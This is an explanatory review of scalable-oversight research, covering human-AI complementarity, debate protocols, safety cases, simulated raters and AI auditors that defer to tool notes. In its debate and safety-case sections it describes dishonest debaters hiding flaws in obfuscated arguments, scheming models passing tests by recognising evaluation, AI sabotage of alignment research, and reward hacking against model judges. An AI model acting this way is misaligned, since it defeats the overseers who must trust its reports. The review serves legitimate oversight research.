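Without help, the human committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%:

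| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

An ideal selector, which picks the correct answer whenever the person or the AI has it, would be right on 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0% of items. Its gain over the better of the two judges always equals the smaller of opportunity and risk, here 12.7 points. If the two made mistakes independently, the opportunity would have been about 21.7%, so people and AI tend to fail on the same items, though far from always.

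Two AI models are wrong on the same items more often than a model and a human committee are. The errors of Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between either model and the human committees. On the items held back for testing, an ideal selector would reach 74.9% accuracy by choosing between the two models, but 79.1% by choosing between Sonnet and people. This is a reason to keep people involved even when they are no more accurate than a second AI.

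In one set of household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. In a set of reports by an AI trader that had received an inside tip, Sonnet called 31 honest reports deceptive that people had judged correctly, and people made the reverse mistake twice.

The 12.7% opportunity is partly due to how the researchers chose their tasks. They rejected datasets on which a test model scored 70% or more, because a nearly perfect AI judge leaves people little to correct. The figure therefore shows what people could add on tasks that are hard for the AI, and it would be much smaller for an AI that is right 98% of the time.

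### How accuracy can rise while oversight gets worse

Shi and colleagues tested improved versions of the two kinds of help from the earlier study. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with reasons. The candidates appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, to discourage people from deferring to its top answer. In the second, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

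Overall, committee accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided task. But on items the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's. On items the AI got right, it rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points.

For Gemini, which was right on 63.4% of items, these figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 items:

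| | Without help | With Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right where Gemini is right (634 items) | 493 | 565 |
| Committee right where Gemini is wrong (366 items) | 132 | 80 |
| Committee right in total | 625 | 645 |
| Right answers available to an ideal selector | 766 | 714 |

With the help, the committees lost 52 correct answers on questions where Gemini was wrong, which are the questions an overseer is there to get right. They gained about 72 where Gemini was already right, but those add nothing to what Gemini could do alone. The net gain of 20 correct answers is therefore misleading as evidence that the help worked.

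This pattern was clear in one of the safety tasks. On detailed unsafe plans for a household robot, committees gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the divided task. The help raised their accuracy on safe plans because it made them more willing to approve plans in general.

In one example, a user asked about "my demographic trend" for eating disorders, and the assistant gave an answer that made sense only if the user was male. When asked about the user's gender, it said that it had no information. All three unaided raters correctly judged this deceptive. Sonnet's top answer was that the assistant had been truthful, but it also listed the correct verdict as an alternative. Two of the three raters who saw both answers chose the wrong one. Across this dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right,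 raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

The divided task had a different weakness because it often left people with nothing to fill in. On a set of questions about world cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. Raters mostly reviewed Gemini's answers, and people do this kind of checking badly when it takes effort.

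These comparisons between helped and unhelped raters are observational, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and can't establish that they assigned people at random. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways. Both AI helpers also worked without web search, while the versions used for comparison could search on two of the datasets. That may explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26.3 points with the candidate answers. On the culture questions, the researchers' software at first discarded a quarter of the unaided ratings because of how people had typed them. Those exclusions accounted for most of the divided task's apparent advantage there.

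The main result is still unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared with two models and two kinds of help, and Xu and colleagues found that help brought a clear improvement only where the AI was right. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

### Choosing between the human and the AI

If help makes people repeat the AI's errors, a developer could instead collect human and AI answers separately and choose between them. Each item that the developer gives to the human can gain or lose a correct answer, so

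accuracy of the combination = accuracy of the AI + AI errors corrected − correct AI answers overruled,

with each term a share of all items. Shi and colleagues tried several rules based on confidence, such as taking whichever answer came with more of it. They tested these in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of human and AI. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items in each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better single judge. Some pairings gained about 1 point over the AI when all the datasets were pooled, out of a possible 12 or 13.

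The rules failed because confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the correct one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adjusting the confidence to match average accuracy doesn't solve this. If an AI is right 65% of the time and its stated confidence is always 65%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check.

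The worst cases are those where the AI is consistently wrong. The researchers sampled five answers from each model and used agreement among them as one measure of confidence. On 39 items about unsafe household tasks, people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule based on agreement kept Sonnet's answer. On three datasets about safety and deception, this rule and two others based on the content of the question all missed the same human corrections, about 59% of those available. On the other five, they jointly missed only 3% or 4%.

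The content-based rules had a language model read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it. The model's instructions drew on what Xu and colleagues had learned about where people do better, such as recognising everyday fraud. On average, this approach did no better than using the AI for every question. The human strengths found in one study apparently didn't carry over to a different set of tasks, which makes it hard to write a general rule about when to ask a person.

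### Beating simple deference

All these results depend on comparing a method with the right baseline. A person who consults an AI nearly always does better than a person alone, but the improvement may come entirely from the AI. An oversight method has to beat deferring to the AI, meaning accepting whatever it says.

Some earlier experiments used a much easier baseline. Tests of debate, where two AIs argue before a judge, often compared it with a single AI that argued for the correct answer only half the time. Deferring to such an AI gives 50% accuracy, whereas a real AI argues for its own best answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten the more realistic baseline of deferring to a modern frontier model's best answer. That baseline would be even harder to beat if training had made the AI more convincing, as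 RLHF can do unintentionally.

Deference also gets harder to beat as AI improves. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the evaluator corrects, and o the share of its correct answers that the evaluator overrules. The evaluator improves on deference only if

(1 − a) × c > a × o.

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the AI answered 75% of questions correctly (a). People corrected about 38% of its errors (c) and overruled about 18% of its correct answers (o), so they corrected errors on 9% of all questions and introduced them on 13%. With an AI this accurate, an evaluator who corrects half of its errors will still do worse than the AI alone if they overrule more than one in six of its correct answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to about one in 200.

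Accuracy treats approving a harmful action and stopping a harmless one as equally bad, which may be wrong for safety. Suppose an AI approves 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a person stops half of the harmful ones and 5% of the others. The person is 94.6% accurate, compared with 99% for the AI. But if approving a harmful action is 50 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, deferring to the AI results in 5,000 units of harm and using the person results in 2,995. So a protocol can be less accurate than deferring to the AI and still be worth using, as long as it catches errors.

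An evaluator who is as accurate as the AI may add nothing, because accepting every answer gives the same accuracy without catching any errors. If the ratings of someone who accepts everything are used as training data, they reward the AI's errors as much as its correct answers. A test of an oversight method should therefore report overall accuracy, the share of AI errors that people catch, and the share of correct answers that they overrule.

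An evaluator may defer to an AI even without being shown its answer. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a person who must decide whether a powerful model's claim to be aligned is true. This person knows what the model will claim and that it is usually right about other things, and may work for a company that wants the answer to be yes. An experiment in which evaluators have no expectations would miss this problem. A more realistic experiment would first tell them the AI's answer, then measure how often the method being tested changes their minds when that answer is wrong.

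## Debate and its assumptions about the judge

People often accept an AI's wrong answer because nothing in front of them contradicts it. In a *debate*, a second AI has a reason to contradict it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on a game with five steps:

1. Two AIs, which can be copies of the same model, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
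3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true thing.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer, because a model trained against an opponent should open with an answer it can defend. People don't have to judge every training debate, since a reward model trained on their verdicts can judge most of them.

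A debate can be far shorter than the reasoning it tests. In a version of an example from Irving and colleagues, an AI called Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, which is two too many. The judge can't count them all, but Bob, her opponent, can ask her how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count and repeats the question. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime.

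Irving and colleagues express the gain in formulas. Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q, given whatever the judge has heard:

| What happens | What the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | H(q) |
| An AI proposes x | Whether some x passes H(q, x) |
| An AI proposes x and an opponent objects with y | Whether some x passes H(q, x, y) whatever y is |

A debater can win if they have some move that works whatever the opponent replies, and each further turn adds another "some" or "whatever" to that condition. If the judge reliably carries out any quick calculation and both debaters play perfectly, debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

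The last row also describes a *critic model*, which points out flaws in another AI's output. This is one-sided debate, because nobody answers the critic. A critic that mentions 29 February 1900 would help a rater reject the faulty date program. But suppose the program is correct, and the critic objects that it treats 2000 as a leap year. A rater who half remembers the century rule might reject the program. In a full debate, the program's author could reply that 2000 was a leap year because it is divisible by 400.

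### The judge that debate assumes

Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This is partly a claim about people, since a refutation works only if the judge accepts it. Irving and colleagues (2018) say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda also from 2018, asks whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are much better than they are at persuasion and deception.

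A biased judge doesn't necessarily break debate. If the judge likes confident statements, both debaters can learn to sound confident. The bias does harm when a liar can exploit it more easily than an honest debater can, as in these cases:

- People show *belief bias*, which means that they judge an argument partly by whether they already believe its conclusion. This hurts the honest debater whenever the truth is surprising.
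- Raters overlook errors in confident answers, and an honest debater sometimes has to admit doubt.
- Attention is limited, and a falsehood of one line may take a paragraph to refute.
- A judge may go on believing a liar's most persuasive point after the opponent has exposed another one as misleading. Short debates work only if one exposed flaw is enough to lose.

Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, giving better judges more weight, training them, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. A majority vote doesn't help with a belief that most judges share. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people with strong prior views about COVID-19. The participants judged claims more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after advice from one, but those with mainstream views gained more than sceptics. So debate can reduce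 belief bias without removing it.

In the first experiment with debate, the method removed most of the judge's errors, and those that remained were concentrated where the honest side had no good reply. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier, which served as the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest program each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The judge's errors with random pixels were fairly scattered, but in the debates the dishonest program mostly won by passing off other digits as an 8 or a 9. This is probably because the programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest one couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have a line.

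### Debaters who have read what the judge hasn't

Most experiments with human judges use questions about a long story that the debaters have read. The judge sees their arguments and quotations from the story, then chooses between two answers, so a random guess is right half the time.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Some also saw quotations that professional writers had picked to support each answer, and some saw the writers' arguments as well. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. People were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument.

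The arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, so the researchers added a round of counter-arguments in Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The 16 carefully selected judges had up to five minutes per judgement. With the arguments and counter-arguments, they did no better than when they saw only the story and the quotations.

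In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made two important changes. Judges couldn't read the story at all, so they depended on the debaters. Judges could also ask questions and continue the debate for as long as they liked. Each extra round lowered a judge's score slightly, by about as much as being 80% sure of the right answer instead of 83%. The software marked genuine quotations, so debaters couldn't invent evidence. The debaters were people, including 12 members of a university debating team.

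The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues to the judge for an assigned answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were a third shorter. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, there was no clear difference between the two. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had better results with AI debaters on the same kind of question, and found that making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth.

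| Experiment | What judges saw | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one argument per side | The story for 90 seconds, quotations, arguments | 68–72% | 72–74% without the arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | The story for up to five minutes, quotations, arguments | 72% | 75% without the arguments |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations and arguments | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
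| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Quotations and arguments | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | Quotations and arguments | 88% | 60% without help |

Debate looks much better in the last three experiments, which compare it with a misleading adviser or no help at all, than in the first two, which compare it with good evidence and no arguments. Judges in the first two experiments could also spend the time reading the story, which may explain part of the difference. None of the comparisons shows that debate beats accepting an AI's own best answer. Michael and colleagues chose consultancy, the setup with the misleading adviser, as a worst case, to represent an AI that training has taught to mislead people.

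Their experiment was also imperfectly controlled, since six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team and the researchers introduced consultancy only after months of debates. Their analysis of the errors is still encouraging for debate. In 46% of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a more skilful debater might find. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the consultant had obscured the evidence, and greater skill would make that problem worse.

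Training could teach an AI different things even if judges' average accuracy were the same 84%. If an honest debater had an 84% chance of winning on every question, honesty would always be the best strategy. But if judges were always right on 84% of questions and always wrong on the other 16%, training would teach the AI to lie on that 16%. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to show each debate to many judges and look for questions on which most of them choose the wrong side.

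### Debaters who understand more than the judge

A quotation can settle a dispute about a story, but a dispute is harder to settle when the judge has all the facts and doesn't understand them. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared these situations using language models as judges. Debate did better than consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on questions about a text that only the debaters could see, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

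Later work with model judges is more favourable to debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested it on code, logic and mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (updated June 2026), and found that it beats consultancy once the weaker judge is capable enough. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that when researchers trained a single model on maths problems to score well with a model judge, the judge's scores kept rising while true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. These results are encouraging for debate as a training method, but a model judge may not have the biases that matter in people, and the problems had known answers.

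*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes 2019 trials at OpenAI in which human judges assessed debates about physics puzzles they found confusing, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of the argument.

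In response, the researchers changed the rules so that each round focused on one disputed claim from the round before, and the last round decided the debate. But a dishonest debater could then use a vague word early on and later give it whatever meaning was convenient. So the researchers added *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the point when the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit. Human debaters can't be copied, but a teammate who has seen only the early part of the debate can stand in for the copy. According to UK AISI, more recent human experiments, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, haven't used cross-examination, and its benefit still needs to be replicated.

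In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that judges recruited online were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so they began accepting only people who got all five questions on a reasoning test right and at least one easy physics question wrong. Debate may therefore need judges who don't know the subject but are unusually careful, and results with such people won't carry over to ordinary raters.

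### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano found that, even under better rules, a dishonest debater can often build an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that, as far as anyone knows, is equally likely to be true or false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these steps must be wrong. Bob knows this, but not which one is wrong. If he asks for more detail, Alice splits each step in the same way. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

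An honest argument may also have 1,024 steps, all correct, and a dishonest opponent can claim that there must be an error somewhere. The two debates look almost the same to the judge. Honest arguments can be complicated too, so it does little good for Bob to object that Alice's argument is suspiciously complicated. An expert's sense that one approach is messier than another is also hard to justify to a layperson.

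Debaters can't always avoid obfuscation by writing everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a person can check is too long for even the AI to produce. Obfuscation therefore threatens debate even when the judge checks individual steps perfectly.

UK AISI's agenda points to *prover-estimator debate*, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025, as a way to avoid the problem under certain conditions. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, not find the false one. The prover then has to pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low.

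In the example, Bob can give both of Alice's steps a probability of 50%, which is far too low to support F. To win, Alice would have to show that one particular estimate is wrong. But she chose A because nobody, including her, could tell whether it was true, so she can't.

The protocol depends on *stability*, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. An honest argument with 1,024 independent steps, all of which have to be true, isn't stable. If the estimator assigns each step a probability of 99%, the whole argument gets a probability of about 0.003%. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that survives small errors, for example because several lines of evidence support the same conclusion. Some true claims may have no such argument.

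The protocol still needs a person who judges the smallest claims correctly. It reduces the work of finding a flaw, but a judge who believes that 1900 was a leap year will give the same wrong answer under any rules. UK AISI's agenda calls for tests with human participants, including tests of how much small changes in the input affect the result. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers, which they describe as its first complete implementation. They report misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory.

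### How much human error a safety case can bear

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask what would have to be true for debate to make an AI safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system won't cause serious harm in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Two of its main claims are that an AI that is good at debate will be mostly honest, and that the company uses the AI where some errors are tolerable.

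An argument of this form can still hold if judges make random mistakes, because honest debaters still win most debates. Predictable mistakes are more dangerous, because debaters can learn to cause them. In the protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debaters predict how a person would answer most questions, which saves a great deal of human time because real people answer only a limited number. But an AI that predicts people's answers well also predicts their errors.

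How much error is tolerable also depends on what the errors are about. If an AI answers 10,000 research questions and lies in ten of them, the company may lose a few days' work, but it may lose far more if one of those lies is about whether the next model is safe.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* is about safety questions of that kind. It notes that experts may disagree even about the pieces of a safety assessment, and this disagreement causes a problem for debate. Suppose that 60% of experts think an experiment is good evidence that a model isn't scheming, and 40% disagree. An AI that argues that the evidence is good wins 60% of debates, and one that argues the opposite wins 40%, so training favours always arguing that it is good. The honest answer is that experts are divided, but an AI that gives this answer wins only if judges reward it for admitting uncertainty.

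Barnes and Christiano encountered a related problem. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who puts the chance at 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98% of the time. Their solution is to score stated probabilities with a rule that heavily penalises overconfidence when the claim turns out to be false. This works if somebody eventually finds out the truth. When experts disagree and nothing settles the matter, there is no outcome to score the probabilities against.

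*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are related. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be scheming or not, and that it passes ten tests. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming one has a 20% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, the probability that this model is scheming falls to about one in ten million. But suppose all ten tests assume that models can't recognise when someone is testing them, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The probability that this model is scheming is then about one in eleven.

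A judge could assess each of the ten tests correctly, given that test's assumptions, and still reach the wrong total, because errors in different tests may be related. The AIs that did the research may share training data, the reviewers may share biases, or the studies may use the same methods. A few key studies would be easier to combine, but the company would then have to trust whoever selected them.

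Debate offers a partial answer, because an opponent can point out a shared assumption. Barnes and Christiano's rules also let debaters give the probability of one claim given that another is true, so they can represent a connection they know about. But someone still has to notice the connection, and the judge has to estimate how much it matters. If the debaters are copies of one model, they may both miss it, and a human judge with the same assumption has no reason to ask about it.

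## Simulated judges and bias-corrected rankings

Training can need far more judgements than people have time to give, so developers often use a language model instead. In *AI feedback*, a developer writes an instruction such as "choose the more honest reply", and a model compares two replies to the same prompt and picks one. These choices can train a reward model, as human raters' choices do, or the judging model can score each reply itself. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* calls training on human and AI feedback a standard part of developing language models.

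A judging model can also output its probability of picking each reply. Suppose the probability of picking reply A is 80% when A comes first and 50% when A comes second. The developer can average the two to 65%, which the choice formula converts into a reward gap of 0.6. Asking raters to judge every pair in both orders would double their work, but a second call to a model takes little compute.

However, all these labels come from one judge, so collecting 10,000 of them is more like asking one rater 10,000 times than asking 10,000 raters, and it can't average out the model's biases. Models also simulate users in some training experiments, such as the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' work, and judges in many tests of debate.

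### Imitating people or judging better

Developers can build a stand-in for a rater either to predict the rater's answer, errors included, or to give a better one. On the date program, a good imitation picks the tidy version that lacks the century rule, which a good judge would reject. If raters are right 80% of the time, so is a perfect imitation of them, but a perfect judge agrees with them only 80% of the time. A developer who measures an AI judge by its agreement with people may therefore penalize it for correct answers.

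A developer who wants correct programs needs the better judge, but one who wants to know whether a new interface will mislead raters needs the imitation. A judge that avoids people's mistakes can't show where people will make them. Simulated hindsight needs both, because the simulated customer should buy what a real customer would, while the model that predicts the outcome should be right about whether the television has 8K resolution.

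### A model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur is the best-known attempt at imitation. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned 160 psychology experiments into written transcripts containing more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far. Training scored the model only on its predictions of people's choices, not on the rest of the text.

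Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned these people's choices a typical probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the tasks. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also did well on some new tasks. The training data included a game about spaceships, and Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the other models when the same game was about magic carpets. It also improved on Llama in logical reasoning, which the training data had left out, but it typically gave the answers people chose a probability of only 19%. The items came from a law school admission test whose questions normally have five options. If these did too, giving every option the same probability would have done about as well.

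Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the answers. They took the four tasks on which it did best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. It beat them on two even when the transcript contained only the person's previous choices. People often repeat or alternate their responses, which a model can learn without understanding the task.

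Ignoring the instruction to choose J isn't clearly a failure, because Centaur's task was to predict a person who, according to the transcript, was not obeying it. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions, so it does use them. The version with only the previous choices is more worrying for anyone who wants to simulate raters, because a model could predict a rater's next click from the last fifty and still be unable to predict how that rater would judge an unusual reply.

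Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it, and that Centaur behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that many participants saw pictures or had to react quickly, while Centaur read a description. That difference matters less for raters of text, who read much the same words as the model. A developer may not need an explanation as long as the predictions are accurate, but without one it is hard to know when they will fail.

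### Simulating particular people

Centaur predicts a person's behaviour from what they have already done in the same experiment. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) instead uses what people say about themselves. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) some of this information about each person and told it to answer as that person would. They left out the questions they were testing and others that overlapped with them.

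The main test was the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances:

| Source of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

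The last row is a sensible benchmark because people don't answer with perfect consistency. The best simulation closed two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency, while demographic details closed about a twentieth. So telling a model to "answer as a 45-year-old woman from Ohio" improves very little on guessing the most common answer.

The extra information didn't improve predictions in the economic games. Predictions from interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everybody would make the average choice. The simulated players behaved more like people who maximise their earnings than the real players did. What people say about themselves may predict what else they will say better than it predicts what they will do with money.

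Simulations that predict individuals well can still misrepresent the population. The best simulations varied only 87% as much as real people on a typical question, and their attitudes were more strongly correlated. In the five experiments, they also exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. This would mislead a developer who used simulated raters to decide how many people to recruit for a test of a new interface. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so overestimating the effect by a factor of 4.9 would make the sample about 24 times too small.

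Park and colleagues didn't ask the simulations to rate AI replies, so the 72.8% figure doesn't measure how accurate the simulations would be as raters. Rating a reply means judging something new, so it may be closer to playing the games than to answering a survey about settled attitudes.

### Why assistants make poor imitations

Developers usually use assistant models as judges and simulated users, and the training that makes these models helpful seems to make them worse at imitating people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using an enlarged collection of experiments with about 208,000 participants. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models that had been trained further.

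The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. But in the Qwen family of models, the difference grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept improving. The difference was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Adding a participant's age, education, nationality and questionnaire answers had almost no effect, which fits Park and colleagues' poor results with demographic details.

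The researchers found that a model's top answer matches people's less often after training, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain why the trained model does worse. They suggest that training towards correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that a base model has picked up from human writing. The same change can therefore make a model a better judge but a worse imitation of people, which is again the conflict between the two aims.

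*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin et al., 2026) shows that preference training would have this effect even if every preference were sound. Suppose that 80% of people answer a question briefly and 20% answer it in detail, and raters score the detailed answers 1 point higher. Training then raises the share of detailed answers, just as it raises the share of sycophantic ones when raters prefer those. Raters may be very pleased with the result, but the model no longer answers as people do. A model that matches people before training will still match them afterwards only if raters value all of people's answers equally.

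To check this, Yuan and colleagues trained models on answers that people had written online, giving some answers more weight than others. Models trained with more weight on popular answers were worse at predicting answers they hadn't seen than models trained with equal weights. Giving unpopular answers more weight also made predictions worse, and random weights reduced accuracy at least as much. The loss comes from the unequal weights, not from anything odd about people's preferences.

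This experiment concerns how people write, though, while a simulated rater has to predict how they judge. There is also contrary evidence from older models. In *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen compared three versions of GPT-3 on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is acceptable, and concluded that human feedback made the models more human-like. The effect may depend on the task and on how heavily developers train their models, which would fit the growing gap in the Qwen family.

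Further training doesn't necessarily make a model less like people. Centaur was made by further training a base model, and it predicted people's behaviour on unseen tasks better than the base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations. A developer who wants a model that imitates people can train one to do so, but is unlikely to get the same result by asking an assistant to imitate them.

### Biases that people don't share

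A model can also fail both to imitate people and to judge better than they do. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave chatbots and people the same moral dilemmas. People tend to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting, which psychologists call *omission bias*, and the chatbots showed this bias more strongly. Most of the chatbots also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, a bias that people didn't show.

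A chatbot biased towards answering "no" may say "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" A developer can detect this bias by asking every question both ways, and can remove much of it by averaging the answers. Averaging doesn't reduce omission bias, because the chatbot favours inaction under either wording.

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that just renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier comparisons between models and people were unreliable. Cheung and colleagues' results are more convincing because those researchers varied the wording deliberately and found the same biases in everyday dilemmas.

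Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, and traced the biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that human shortcuts often work well, and that anyone correcting a model's biases has to choose which shortcuts to keep. Horter and colleagues faced the same problem with the sunk cost fallacy in their bias detector.

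### Auditors that trust their tools

AI judges often work with other software, and they can defer to it much as people do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to decide whether pieces of C and C++ code were vulnerable. The models also received notes from a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes were true, while others were fabricated *assurances* that a missing safety check was present or fabricated *alarms* that an existing check was missing. The models could have refuted both kinds of fabricated note by reading the code.

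One model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on safe functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but as few as 28% of the false assurances.

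The difference was mostly in whether the model checked the note. In a date program, for example, a judge with this pattern would accept the note "leap years handled correctly" but investigate "leap years not handled". When Liu and Gao asked the model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. They then fixed their hypothesis before testing seven new models and found the same pattern on average, although neither kind of note influenced one of the models.

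Liu and Gao borrowed several remedies from research on people. These are the results for deepseek-chat on vulnerable functions with false assurances:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 points, not significant |
| Present each assurance as a claim to verify | 64% → 82% at first, but 38% → 45% on new functions, not significant |
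| Have the model judge the code before it sees the notes | +5 points |
| Check each note in a separate step, then show which ones the code contradicts | 54% → 66% on new functions |

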